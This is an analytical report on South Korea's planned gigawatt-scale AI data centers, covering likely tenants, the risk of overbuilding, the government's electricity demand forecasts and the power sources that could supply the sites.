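At the July summit, Korean and US companies agreed to "pursue joint investment" in 5 GW of data centers with 2 million GPUs, according to The Korea Times. The government did not publish a breakdown, but the deals announced around the summit happen to add up to 5 GW:

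- Nvidia and SK Telecom signed letters of intent for up to 2 GW.
- Naver intends to expand its Nvidia-based capacity to 1 GW.
- Anthropic and SK Telecom signed a memorandum for a "GW-class" data center.
- Amazon Web Services and SK Telecom want to secure "GW-class" capacity in the long term.

The last two come from Kim (2026), in *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic*, and counting each as exactly one gigawatt is an assumption. If officials reached the total this way, 4 GW of it belongs to SK. Alternatively, the 5 GW may be SK's first phase. In either case, the government had already counted this capacity in June.

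The Nvidia letters very probably overlap with SK's first 5 GW. According to *SK그룹, 엔비디아와 5000억 달러 규모 AI 협력…글로벌 빅테크 동맹 확대* (임, 2026), they put into practice a plan for a gigawatt-scale "AI factory" that the companies agreed on in June. SK Telecom mentioned the same AI factory when it announced its 15 GW program in July. It has not said whether all 2 GW would fall within the first 5 GW or some would come later, but nothing suggests that SK now plans 7 GW by 2029.

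The letters also leave open who would pay. The companies announced no commercial terms or committed investment, according to StorageReview's *Korea AI Summit*. At SK's July estimate, 2 GW would cost 140 trillion won, more than a quarter of the first-phase budget.

Nvidia would mainly be a supplier in this project. According to NVIDIA, the companies described a cloud service in June for Korean businesses and industries, with SK Telecom providing the computing. SK would have to buy or finance the chips itself and find many smaller customers to rent them. That is riskier than leasing a hall to one technology company, and it makes the rule of securing customers first harder to follow.

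### Who would rent the capacity

Few companies can pay $12 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing. The likely anchor tenants are large cloud companies and AI developers, nearly all of them American, and the same names appear in several Korean projects.

Anthropic, the most important example, is in exclusive talks to become the anchor tenant at Donghae, the Korea Economic Daily reported on 30 November, two days after GS broke ground. Neither company has confirmed this, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026). The two have reportedly signed a nonbinding letter of intent that gives Anthropic an exclusive negotiating period. *Anthropic in Talks to Anchor Asia's Largest AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also considering buying a stake in the project. No rent or capacity figures are public.

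A lease with Anthropic would change Donghae's prospects more than any other event, because lenders could judge the project by Anthropic's ability to pay. But Anthropic also signed a memorandum with SK Telecom in July. If it takes a gigawatt from GS, it may want less from SK, so counting it as a customer for both could overstate demand.

Anthropic's American projects suggest what kind of deal GS could expect. The investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund a group of new US data centers while Anthropic pays rent, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). In the Texas deal that 정 describes, the developer Hut 8 is building the site, Nvidia holds the lease, and the cloud company Lambda runs the computers that Anthropic rents. Arrangements like these let an AI developer use a very large data center without financing its construction. GS would still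 have to find investors like Macquarie and GIC to own and fund the data centers.

Amazon Web Services is the only large foreign customer with a first-phase project under construction. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in September that talks with global technology companies about expanding Ulsan were moving quickly and that he hoped to announce a plan soon (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). In late October, SK Hyper said it was still in talks with technology companies.

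OpenAI has been discussing cooperation with Samsung and SK, and Microsoft is pursuing another data center in Busan that is not part of the 8.4 GW target. 김 (2026), in *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?*, suggests watching whether these projects break ground. That is a sensible test for Ulsan, but it has limits, since GS broke ground in Donghae without a signed tenant.

### The case for selling computing abroad

SK Telecom argues that the world will be short of data centers for years. It cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that global demand will grow by 19–22% a year and that the United States alone will be about 15 GW short by 2030. At 20% a year, demand doubles in less than four years. The American shortfall would be almost twice the size of Korea's first phase, so Korea would need to attract only part of that unmet demand to fill it.

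Foreign developers are also planning on this scale. OpenAI's Stargate project aims for 10 GW and Meta has planned 5 GW at a single site, according to *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'* (이, 2026). Korea's entire first phase would have less capacity than Stargate.

Korea also has advantages as a host. SK Telecom points to the local supply of high-bandwidth memory, steady electricity from nuclear and gas plants, and long experience of running chip factories, which also need a lot of uninterrupted power. The memory is the least convincing of these, because Nvidia can ship a finished system containing Korean memory to any country. The electricity is a better argument if the grid can deliver it to the sites.

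How much Korea would earn depends on who owns the chips. If foreign tenants brought their own, the example above implies that they would pay about 1.4 trillion won a year per gigawatt to the landlord and 1.2 trillion for electricity. Together, these payments would total about 22 trillion won a year for all 8.4 GW, roughly a fifth of SK Hynix's sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Korean companies that owned the chips would take in about six times as much, but most of it would go toward paying for equipment designed abroad.

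Data centers provide few jobs once construction ends. GS estimates that building the first half of Donghae will take about 70,000 workers in total, but that operating it will support only about 1,000 jobs, including indirect ones. The stronger economic argument is that a home market would let Korean makers of cooling, power equipment and AI chips prove their products before selling them abroad.

Washington is scrutinizing government help for exports, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026). Cheap loans or electricity for data centers that sell computing abroad could therefore become a trade issue, although American tenants could benefit most from that support.

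### The risk of building too much

The main reason for doubt is that Korean companies already have enough data center space, so the plan relies on a small number of foreign customers who can also choose the United States, the Gulf states or Japan. If two or three of them cut their budgets, most of the first phase would not be needed.

Chey, whose group plans a gigawatt of data centers in Ulsan, told a forum there in September that AI had to make enough profit to pay for its own growth. He said a bubble could form if the capital flowing into AI failed to earn a return.

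Investors became more nervous in the autumn, partly about how companies would finance AI projects and whether the spending would pay off. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

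Falling share prices matter in Korea because SK Hyper is trying to complete its first fundraising. Investors were already worried in October about AI profits and the credit risk of data centers, 财闻 reported. They can now ask for higher interest rates, a larger stake or a signed lease before they pay. The three-percentage-point rise in interest rates in the earnings example would cost SK about 6.7 trillion won a year across 5 GW. The falling share prices do not prove that the world needs less computing, and customers' plans have not obviously shrunk.

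If demand fell short, some builders would lose more than others. SK has promised to find customers before it builds, so weak demand would mostly leave its sites unbuilt, and SK would lose what it had spent on some land and substations. GS has begun without a tenant but is starting with 100 MW, which limits its early losses to a little over a trillion won. Naver and the cloud business that SK plans with Nvidia face more risk because they would own the chips. Chips left idle for a year lose about a fifth of a five-year working life, whereas an empty data hall can still be leased later.

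## How much electricity the plans would use

A data center's electricity use depends on how heavily customers use it, since an idle chip draws much less power than a working one. If customers filled the whole first phase, it would use about 55 TWh a year, or 9% of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025. The planned chip plants would use more than twice as much.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

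Park Wooyoung of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, a government-funded research body, estimated in August that the data centers in both phases would use 121 TWh a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors*. That is 75% of the 161 TWh their 18.4 GW would use at full power all year, a ratio known as the load factor. Park expected 20 GW of new chip plants to use another 140 TWh, a load factor of 80%. Chip plants run day and night, partly because an interruption can ruin the wafers in production.

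| Project | Capacity | Load factor | Use per year | Share of 2025 generation (596 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers, first phase | 8.4 GW | 75% | 55 TWh | 9% |
| AI data centers, both phases | 18.4 GW | 75% | 121 TWh | 20% |
| Chip plants, by 2041 | 20 GW | 80% | 140 TWh | 23% |
| Chip plants and both phases of data centers | 38.4 GW | 77% | About 260 TWh | 44% |

The total is about as much electricity as all South Korean industry uses now, according to *이재명정부의 전기본…'졸속'에 '속도전' '일방적 자료'* (정종오, 2026).

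Other load factors give quite different results for the first phase. The government's previous electricity plan projected that data centers would use 30 TWh in 2038, with a peak of 6.2 GW, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Electricity Consumption Increased Sixfold in 4 Years*. That is a load factor of 55%, at which 8.4 GW would use 41 TWh. SK estimates that its own 5 GW would use 50 TWh, which probably includes cooling as well as the computers. At the same ratio, the first phase would use 84 TWh.

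Much less of this demand is likely to arrive by 2029. The 1.5 GW with firm completion dates would use about 10 TWh a year, less than 2% of national generation. That is still more than the 8.2 TWh given in the previous plan for all the country's data centers in 2025.

### How the government forecasts demand

Every two years the government draws up a Basic Plan that forecasts electricity demand for 15 years and sets which power plants the country will need. The 12th Basic Plan runs to 2040. A committee that includes university economists and engineers prepares its demand forecast in three steps:

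1. An economic model projects how electricity use will grow with the economy. The committee calls the result "model demand".
2. The committee adds demand that past data would miss. This comes from advanced industries (mainly chips), data centers, and electrification, which means replacing fuels with electricity in cars, heating and factories.
3. It subtracts "demand management", the savings it expects from efficiency programs and from paying customers to use less when supply is tight.

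In April the committee projected demand of 657.6 TWh in 2040, according to Asia Business Daily's *Peak Power Demand Projected to Reach 131.8 GW by 2040*. It started from a model demand of 612 TWh, added 29 TWh for advanced industries, 26.5 TWh for data centers and 113 TWh for electrification, then subtracted about 123 TWh of savings.

Bizhankook's *Inflated by 6 Times Due to 'Rosy' Semiconductor Outlook* reports that on 20 August, after the mega-projects were announced, the committee raised its forecast of electricity use in 2040 to 847.3 TWh, 29% more than in April. The forecast for advanced industries rose from 29 to 170.5 TWh, and for AI data centers from 26.5 to 84.9 TWh.

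The committee had also changed how it estimated data center demand. For the April estimate, Kim Jihyo of KAIST, a science and technology university, had built a model based on the number of servers in use. This replaced an older method that relied on applications to KEPCO. In August the committee added the investment plans that companies had announced since April. That brought back a weakness of the older method, because a company can announce or apply for more than it will build.

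### Why the peak matters

Yearly electricity use largely determines how much fuel power stations burn, but the number of power stations a country needs depends on peak demand, the highest demand at any moment. Grid operators have to match supply and demand second by second, and storage can cover only part of a shortfall. A country can therefore generate enough electricity over a year and still run short on a hot August afternoon.

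South Korea's power reserve is already fairly thin at peak demand. Before the summer of 2026, the energy ministry forecast a record peak of 98.8 GW, with 8.2 GW of capacity in reserve (Herald Business). At a load factor of 75%, the first phase of data centers would draw 6.3 GW on average. Running at that peak without any new power plants, they would cut the reserve to less than 2 GW.

The planners want 22% more generating capacity than the expected peak to allow for breakdowns and forecasting errors, so each extra gigawatt of peak demand requires 1.22 GW of power plants. Money Today's *Projected 70% Increase in Peak Power Demand by 2040* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%* (2026) report the following changes to the committee's main scenario for 2040. The demand management row is the difference between the sum of the other components and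 the published total.

| Part of the 2040 peak (GW) | April | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model demand | 124.8 | 125.8 | +1.0 |
| Advanced industries | 4.0 | 24.6 | +20.6 |
| AI data centers | 4.0 | 11.9 | +7.9 |
| Electrification | 17.2 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
| Demand management | −18.2 | −20.9 | −2.7 |
| **Peak** | **131.8** | **158.4** | **+26.6** |

Chips and data centers add 28.5 GW, but the peak rises by only 26.6 GW. The committee must have assumed larger savings in August, since nothing else in the sum offsets the difference. Similarly, chips and data centers add 200 TWh to yearly use, while the total rises by 190 TWh.

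The new forecast depends on 20.9 GW of savings, more than the entire addition for AI data centers. The previous plan's draft assumed 16.3 GW by 2038, according to Shin & Kim's *｢제11차 전력수급기본계획｣ 실무안 공개* (2024). If customers save less than forecast, the peak will be higher than 158.4 GW even if nobody builds an extra data center.

### Which projects the committee counted

The committee left out the second phase of data centers. It had investment plans for 20.8 GW of contracted power, but it considered only 10.8 GW now and left the other 10 GW to the next Basic Plan. In other words, the government's energy planners did not treat the 18.4 GW target as firm enough to build power plants for. If SK opened the second phase by 2035, demand in 2040 would be well above the forecast.

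The 10.8 GW figure is 2.4 GW more than the 8.4 GW the government announced for the first phase. The difference may be other companies' data centers, or GS's Donghae campus may have been counted twice, since its capacity is also 2.4 GW. An allowance for cooling cannot explain the difference, because it would also have raised the second-phase figure, which stayed at 10 GW.

For chips, the committee counted nearly all the contracted power, 36.8 GW of about 40 GW. In Asia Business Daily's *Additional Nuclear Power Plant Construction Should Be Determined by Public Opinion*, Climate and Energy Minister Kim Sung-whan put the two largest clusters alone at 21 GW, with 15 GW at Yongin and 6 GW at Gwangju.

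The Institute's 260 TWh is close to the 255 TWh that the committee added for chips and data centers, but this is largely a coincidence. Park counted both phases of data centers and 140 TWh for chips, while the committee counted one phase and 170.5 TWh for chips.

### The objections

Critics mainly object that the committee treated companies' wishes as actual demand. Kim Byung-kwon, who directs a research group called the Reform Platform for a Green Future, told Bizhankook that the mega-projects reflect the hopes of a handful of companies during a boom. Kim wants the planners to check whether even the first phase can be built and run at full capacity.

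An audit at KEPCO found that 67.7% of notices of planned electricity use were not genuine (김동효, 2026, *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’…정밀 수요예측 체계 시급*). Developers risked little by filing those notices, whereas SK, GS and Naver have made public promises, so the share that isn't genuine is probably lower for the first phase. But some of SK's planned capacity has no site, and that part is still closer to a request for power than to a project.

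The committee published a main scenario and a higher one, but no low one. The higher scenario has a peak of 165 GW and differs mainly in assuming faster economic growth. Both include the same 11.9 GW for AI data centers, so the published range doesn't reflect any uncertainty about their demand. At a forum in April, Yoo Seunghoon of Seoul National University of Science and Technology had asked for a slower scenario, and Kim Eunseong of the research group Next had warned that the forecast would be biased upward if it ignored industries whose demand may shrink, such as petrochemicals.

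A low scenario could assume that half of the August additions for chips and data centers never arrive. The peak would then be about 144 GW, and the country would need about 17 GW less generating capacity, equal to the output of twelve large nuclear reactors.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast because the government has not published its models and data. Han Ga-hee of the campaign group Solutions for Our Climate complained that experts cannot tell whether the figures are too high or too low. Choi In-sun of the energy company H Energy asked what the committee assumed about the efficiency of future chips and servers. That assumption matters a good deal in a forecast to 2040, since owners will have replaced the first generation of chips at least twice by then. More efficient chips would not necessarily reduce demand, though, because an owner with a fixed grid connection can install more of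 them.

Minister Kim argued at the August forum that a company can prepare an AI data center in two or three years, while power plants and lines take much longer. This is a reasonable defense of the timing, because the electricity would come too late if the government waited for every lease. The committee added that it had counted only demand backed by concrete plans, and it did leave out the second phase, which partly supports that claim. The argument is stronger for projects such as Donghae, where work has begun, than for sites that SK has yet to choose. The government can add those sites in the next plan, two years from now.

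### Does the forecast count the same demand twice?

Chip plants are a large part of South Korea's economic growth, so critics say that the economic model already includes electricity for new plants and that the committee counts it again when it adds company plans. The committee says it removed any overlap.

Suppose a country uses 100 TWh of electricity a year and its planners expect economic growth to raise that to 150 TWh. Chip plants caused a fifth of past increases, so the forecast increase of 50 TWh already includes 10 TWh for chip plants. Chipmakers then announce new plants that would use 30 TWh a year. Adding all 30 TWh to the forecast gives 180 TWh, but this counts 10 TWh twice. The correct total is 170 TWh.

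The error stays at 10 TWh however many fabs the companies announce, because the model contained only that much. It grows only if the planners also raise their economic forecast because of the new fabs, since the model then adds more electricity for the same fabs.

The committee raised its economic forecast in August, but this added only 1 GW to the peak. The older overlap could be bigger, because model demand in 2040 is about 30 GW above the 2025 peak of 95.9 GW. If chip plants caused a fifth of that growth, as in the example, and the committee removed none of it, the forecast would be 6 GW too high. Double counting would then explain less than a quarter of the August increase.

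The committee appears to have removed at least part of the overlap. It describes its 24.6 GW for advanced industries as a net increase, and that figure is 12 GW below the contracted power it counted. Some of the gap is power that fabs reserve but never draw, and the rest may be overlap, but the amount can't be determined without the unpublished model. Minister Kim has confirmed that the overlap existed, saying that earlier forecasts based on economic growth already included some demand from chips and data centers.

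Double counting is a fair question, but the plans' total electricity use depends far more on whether the companies build the fabs and data centers at all.

### The retreat in October

By autumn the minister partly agreed with the critics. On 26 October Kim told lawmakers that fewer data center projects were definite than he had expected, and that companies' estimates at the time of the June briefing had been very optimistic. Planners had followed those estimates as far as they could, according to *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'* (송, 2026). Kim said he could not put vague demand into the plan.

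The government is considering cutting 3 to 4 GW from the 11.9 GW for AI data centers, according to 서울신문's *AIDC 전력 수요 생각보다 안 커”… 3~4GW 제외될 듯* (2026). That would undo two-fifths to half of the August increase for data centers. Their yearly electricity use would fall by 21 to 29 TWh, to roughly 60 TWh.

The peak would fall only from 158.4 GW to about 155 GW, because chips account for most of the increase and Kim's remarks concerned data centers. A long slump in memory prices would change the country's electricity needs much more than canceling a few data centers.

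In early December the revised forecast was still not public. Kim expected to present the plan to the National Assembly in late December or early January instead of October, because a citizens' panel on nuclear power was not due to meet until 11 December.

### Whether data centers could use less at peak hours

Electricity demand peaks for only a few hours on a few days of the year, so a data center that cut its use at those times would spare the country from building a power plant without using much less electricity overall. An operator can pause model training and resume it later from a saved copy, with some delay. Inference is harder to postpone because users are waiting for answers, although an operator with several sites could send some requests to another region. Batteries could also power part of a site for an hour or two.

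The main obstacle is the price of the chips. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data center, equipment, buildings and upkeep cost about 15.3 trillion won a year, or 1.75 billion won an hour. Switching everything off for an hour would save only about 170 million won in electricity, so no owner would do it to lower the power bill.

The yearly cost looks much more manageable. Shutting down completely for 50 hours a year would waste about 87 billion won, around 0.5% of the data center's annual running and repayment costs. Smaller cuts would cost less. If the first phase reduced its average draw of 6.3 GW by a quarter during the worst hours, peak demand would fall by 1.6 GW and the country could do without 1.9 GW of generating capacity, more than one large reactor provides.

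The August forecast does not seem to assume that AI data centers will cut their power use when national demand peaks. AI data centers using 84.9 TWh a year would draw 9.7 GW on average, but the committee expects them to draw 11.9 GW at the national peak, perhaps because cooling takes the most power in hot weather. The 20.9 GW of demand management could include some such cuts, but the committee has not published a breakdown.

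Landlords such as GS could not promise by themselves to cut electricity use, since their tenants would control the servers. The lease would have to require the cuts, so KEPCO would need to include them in its terms for connecting the site before the tenant signs. In June the government promised AI data centers a special electricity tariff, and it could reserve the lowest rate for sites that agree to use less when the grid is short of power.

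## Where the electricity could come from

Until about 2030, South Korea could run its new data centers mostly on existing power plants and two nearly finished reactors. The 1.5 GW of data centers with firm completion dates would use about 10 TWh a year, which existing gas plants could supply by running slightly more. Supply gets harder in the 2030s, when new chip plants and more data centers would need power while the government closes its coal plants.

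A data center takes two to three years to build, so which power sources can help depends largely on how quickly they can be built. Renewable plants and batteries take one to five years, according to figures from KEPCO's research institute reported by 이 (2026) in *석탄 단계적 퇴출, 재생E는 확대…'2040 전환' 관건은 전력망 시간차*. Large reactors take well over a decade. The building costs below are rough estimates based on recent Korean projects and exclude fuel and grid connections.

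| Option | Capacity | When it could deliver | Building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plants with spare output | 3–5 GW in the southwest | Now | None |
| Saeul 3 and 4 reactors | 2.8 GW | First half of 2027 and of 2028 | Mostly spent |
| Solar | Most of the 59 GW still missing from the 100 GW goal | 1–5 years per project | 1–1.5 trillion won per GW |
| Batteries | No fixed total | 1–5 years per project | About 0.3 trillion won per GWh stored |
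| New gas plants | 13.6 GW to replace coal | 3–5 years each; all by 2036 | 1–2 trillion won per GW |
| Shin Hanul 3 and 4 reactors | 2.8 GW | 2032 and 2033 | About 4 trillion won per GW |
| Offshore wind | 45 GW by 2040 | Mostly the 2030s | 6 trillion won per GW or more |
| Small modular reactor at Gijang | About 0.7 GW | Mid-2030s at the earliest | Unproven |
| Two large reactors at Yeongdeok | 2.8 GW | 2037–38 | 4 trillion won per GW or more |
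| Up to four further large reactors | 5.6 GW | About 2040 or later | 4 trillion won per GW or more |

A gigawatt of solar panels costs about a third as much as a gigawatt of nuclear reactors but generates less than a fifth as much electricity over a year, so comparing cost per gigawatt makes solar look cheaper than it is. For the data center companies, though, how soon the electricity is available matters more than its price, because electricity is a small part of their costs and a delay would leave expensive chips idle.

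### Power that is available before 2030

On 21 October 2026 South Korea had 46.8 GW of gas plants, 41 GW of renewables, 40.7 GW of coal plants and 26 GW of reactors, according to Enerdata's *South Korea’s renewables overtake coal's share on capacity mix (41 GW)* (2026). The gas plants could generate 410 TWh a year if they ran without a break. The data centers with firm dates would need 2.4% of that, and the whole first phase would need 13%. Many gas plants stand idle outside peak hours, so they could cover either amount over a year, but at peak demand a full first phase would use up most of the country's reserve.

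The climate ministry estimates that the southwest has a surplus of 3 to 5 GW, but the four Gwangju fabs would need 6.3 GW, as Nam (2026) reports in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*. SK's planned gigawatt of data centers in the region would draw on the same surplus. A data center that opened in 2029 could use the surplus at first, because the fabs are not due to start mass production until June 2030. After that, the region would need new power plants or electricity from elsewhere.

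Private coal plants on the east coast, near GS's Donghae campus, are owed more than 1 trillion won. Bizhankook attributes the problem to transmission limits and mismatched demand. A large customer nearby would let the plants run more. This is the quickest and cheapest option, but it would make the country's first gigawatt-scale AI campus rely on coal.

The two reactors at Saeul, in Ulsan, are the largest addition of low-carbon power due this decade. At 85% of full output, they would generate about 21 TWh a year, twice what the data centers with firm dates would use. Their operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, expects to finish one in the first half of 2027 and the other a year later. Planners scheduled both long before the AI boom, so data centers would have to share the output with other customers, whose demand is also growing.

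New gas plants would open late for the first phase. They usually take three to five years to build, and turbine makers have long backlogs, so a plant approved in 2027 would probably open in 2030 or later. Smaller gas engines at a data center site could start sooner and shorten the company's wait for a grid connection, but they would increase fuel costs and local pollution.

Solar farms and batteries can keep pace with data centers. Batteries don't generate electricity, but they can supply it at peak demand, when the system is weakest. Supplying the first phase's average draw of 6.3 GW for four hours would take about 25 GWh of batteries and cost roughly 8 trillion won, less than 2% of the first phase's 550 trillion won.

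### The goal of 100 GW by 2030

On 4 August 2026 the climate ministry presented President Lee with a strategy to make South Korea an "electrostate", a country that runs AI and advanced industry on carbon-free electricity. *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy* (Jung, 2026) lists its main parts. The ministry wants to reach 100 GW of renewable capacity ahead of schedule, with large solar farms on reclaimed land and near the North Korean border, more rooftop panels and faster offshore wind projects. Nuclear reactors would continue to provide baseload, the steady output needed at all hours. The plan calls for storing surplus power in batteries and in pumped hydro plants, which pump water uphill and later let it run down through turbines. The ministry also promised new electricity pricing and a separate regulator.

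In late September the ministry followed up with a plan to redesign the grid for more than 100 GW of renewable energy by the target year of 2030, according to Enerdata's *South Korea plans to accommodate over 100 GW of renewable energy* (2026).

With 41 GW installed in October, the country has to add 59 GW by the end of 2030, or about 14 GW a year. It had 37 GW in 2025, so it has recently been adding about 5 GW a year, if the two counts cover the same plants. At that pace it would have about 62 GW at the end of 2030. The ministry's later targets require less than 13 GW a year in the 2030s, so builders would have to reach their fastest pace almost immediately.

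Even 100 GW of solar and wind capacity would generate only about 150 TWh a year, according to an estimate by Park Wooyoung of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, reported by Asia Business Daily. That is 17% of the 876 TWh it would generate at full output all year, because solar panels produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, and wind turbines often turn slowly. The chip plants and both phases of data centers would use 260 TWh, so Park concluded that the country also needs reactors and storage.

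The comparison overstates what renewables could contribute to the new demand, because existing customers already use the output of the first 41 GW. The 59 GW still to come would add only about 88 TWh a year, a third of the new demand. But the comparison also sets supply in 2030 against later demand, since the 260 TWh includes data centers planned for 2035 and chip plants planned for 2041. The first phase alone would use 55 TWh a year, less than the added renewables would generate.

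Even if solar panels generate as much electricity in a year as a data center uses, the site still needs power at night. A one-gigawatt site at a 75% load factor draws a steady 0.75 GW, or 18 GWh a day. Solar panels in Korea average about 15% of their maximum output, so each gigawatt of panels produces 3.6 GWh on an average day, and the site would need 5 GW of them. If the panels delivered their power over nine hours, the site could use a little under 7 GWh directly and would need about 11 GWh from batteries for the other fifteen hours. Allowing for charging losses, the site would need about 5.5 GW of panels and 12 GWh of batteries.

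At the rough prices above, this would cost between 9 and 12 trillion won, compared with 65 trillion for the data center. That is affordable, but land is a bigger obstacle. Supplying the whole first phase this way would take about 46 GW of panels, more than the country's current renewable capacity. They would cover about 460 square kilometers, roughly three-quarters of the area of Seoul.

The batteries would only get the site through an average night. In a week with half the usual sunshine, the site would fall 63 GWh short, more than five times what the batteries hold. Building enough storage for a few such weeks a year would be very expensive, so other power plants have to fill the gap, and for the next decade those will be mostly gas plants.

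### What can arrive after 2030

Offshore wind is the most useful renewable source for a data center because it also produces power at night and in winter. The government's provisional outlook includes 45 GW of offshore wind by 2040 (이, 2026, *2040년 220GW e에너지 빅뱅 전략…15년간 6배 늘린다*). At a typical average output of 35% of capacity, those turbines would generate about 138 TWh a year, more than both phases of data centers would use. Offshore wind is also the most expensive of the established options to build. Developers need specialized ships, long cables to shore, and the consent of fishing communities and the military, so most of the 45 GW would come in the second half of the 2030s.

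Nuclear reactors suit a steady load better than any renewable source. They run day and night without carbon emissions, and their fuel is cheap. Two are under construction at Shin Hanul, on the east coast. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power has chosen Yeongdeok, on the same coast, for the next pair, according to Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea Picks Sites for New Nuclear Power Projects*.

The minister, Kim Sung-whan, has gone further, saying that the existing Hanbit and Saeul plants could each take two more reactors. Nam reports that building a reactor typically takes about 15 years, but that Kim thinks it could take around seven once the site is secure. Past construction times give little support for Kim's estimate. For the six most recent reactors of the same design, the average time from entry in a Basic Plan to completion is at least 16 years and 9 months, according to 김규남 (2026), *원전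 공론화 파행… 바늘 허리에 실 매려다, 꼬여버린 시간표*. They came in more than seven years late on average, for reasons that included forged test certificates for cables, stricter earthquake rules and long safety reviews.

Some of those delays need not happen again, and a reactor at an existing plant would not require a search for a site. But even the government's previous electricity plan allowed 13 years and 11 months for a new reactor. On that schedule, work that started in January 2027 would finish in December 2040, too late for either phase of data centers.

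The spent fuel pools at Hanbit, the plant nearest to Gwangju, were more than 85% full in March and should reach capacity by 2030, Nam reports. Local opposition has delayed a new storage building that the operator began designing in 2023. More reactors would need still more storage, and residents of the region are already protesting against the proposal.

Small modular reactors (SMRs) are supposed to shorten construction because a factory can make much of the reactor and ship it to the site. The operator plans Korea's first at Gijang, in Busan. Developers are still working on its design, the i-SMR, so its cost and construction time are unproven. SMRs may be politically easier to build than a large plant. The Asia Business Daily's *Power Facilities Must Increase 1.4 Times in 15 Years* cites conservative lawmaker Kim Sohee's suggestion to build them where coal plants close, since these places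 have grid connections and workers who need jobs. An SMR could power a second or third generation of chips at Ulsan or Donghae, but not the first.

### The supply side of the 12th Basic Plan

As of early December 2026, the government had proposals but no final decisions on the power plants in the 12th Basic Plan. The climate ministry and the planning committee presented the proposals at public forums in August and September, before Kim signaled that the forecast for data centers was too high.

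| Source | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 163 GW in 2035 and 220 GW in 2040, including 155 GW of solar and 45 GW of offshore wind | Provisional |
| Coal | Close all 60 units by 2040, keeping up to 10 in reserve | Reserve under review |
| Gas | Replace 27 coal units (13.6 GW) by 2036 | Carried over from earlier plans |
| Pumped hydro | Replace 12 coal units (6.8 GW) that close in 2037–38 | Preferred option |
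| Reactors in the previous plan | Two at Yeongdeok and an SMR at Gijang | Sites chosen |
| Further reactors | Up to four, at Hanbit and Saeul | Undecided |

If the country built all 220 GW of renewables and they ran at an average capacity factor of 17%, they would generate 330 TWh in 2040. The capacity added after October 2026 would account for about 268 TWh of that, slightly more than the 260 TWh the mega-projects would use. That would leave little to replace coal or power the electric cars and heat pumps in the same forecast.

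The plan for coal plants is the most detailed. The 60 coal units have a combined capacity of 39.5 GW, and 39 of them will reach the end of their 30-year design life by 2038 (황, 2026, *석탄발전 60기, 2040년까지 멈출 수 있나*). The other 21, which total 19.1 GW, would still be usable in 2040. The government wants to shut these early, between 2037 and 2039, and would have to decide how to compensate the owners. Some of the replacement gas plants would be built near customers instead of on the old coal sites. *2040년 석탄발전 21기 조기폐지 추진…최대 10기 '안보전원' 검토* (이, 2026) mentions gas plants in the capital region and the southwest that would replace four units at Yeongheung and Dangjin.

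The reserve of up to ten units would stay out of the electricity market and restart only in an emergency. Keeping a unit ready to restart at short notice means paying for staff, fuel and maintenance all year. Mothballing it is cheaper but makes a restart slower and more expensive. Song Yong-hyun of the research group Next objected at the September forum, saying the planners should first show how much reserve capacity is missing. Park Si-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, warned that without a firm limit on running hours, the reserve could become a way to delay closure.

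Song's question matters because the proposals leave a large gap at peak demand. To meet the August forecast of 158.4 GW with a 22% margin, the country would need about 193 GW of reliable capacity. By 2040 it might have 116 GW from reactors (35 GW), gas (61 GW), pumped hydro (11 GW) and reserve coal (9 GW), assuming every existing reactor and gas plant is still running. On a winter evening, solar panels would add nothing, and offshore wind at its average output would add 16 GW. Batteries, other renewables or more gas plants would have to provide the remaining capacity, roughly 60 GW.

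On 18 August, two weeks after presenting the clean-power strategy, Minister Kim acknowledged that gas generation would "inevitably" rise somewhat, according to *가스발전 늘리고, 석탄 유지하고⋯기후부 맞나* (정종오, 2026). The country would need gas even if it met every renewable target, so running AI "entirely" on clean energy is at best a distant aim.

A 300-member citizens' panel, due to meet from 11 to 13 December, is supposed to help settle the nuclear question. The organizers decided to ask members for upper and lower limits on nuclear power's share of generation instead of a yes or no, as 김은재 (2026) reports in *원전 비중 ‘몇 %가 적정?’*. The government then intends to finish the plan by February 2027, according to 옥기원 (2026) in *찬반 갈등에 흔들리는 원전 공론화*.

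Both supporters and critics of nuclear power object to the process. Environmental groups refused to nominate experts, calling it a way to justify more reactors. On 23 November the three pro-nuclear experts suspended their participation because the organizers would not ask the panel to choose a nuclear share for 2050. One of them, Jeong Beom-jin of Kyung Hee University, told 김규남 that a debate ending in 2040 makes no sense when the previous plan already fixes supply until 2038. The other side replies that no official demand forecast for 2050 exists, and Jeong conceded that the panel could hardly choose a percentage without one.

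Jeong is right about the timing. A new reactor could open around 2040 at the earliest, so the panel's answer will have almost no effect on the power available to the planned data centers. It could still affect investment in the 2030s, because developers will be slower to build wind farms and batteries if they expect competition from several new reactors.

### Idle gas plants and spring surpluses

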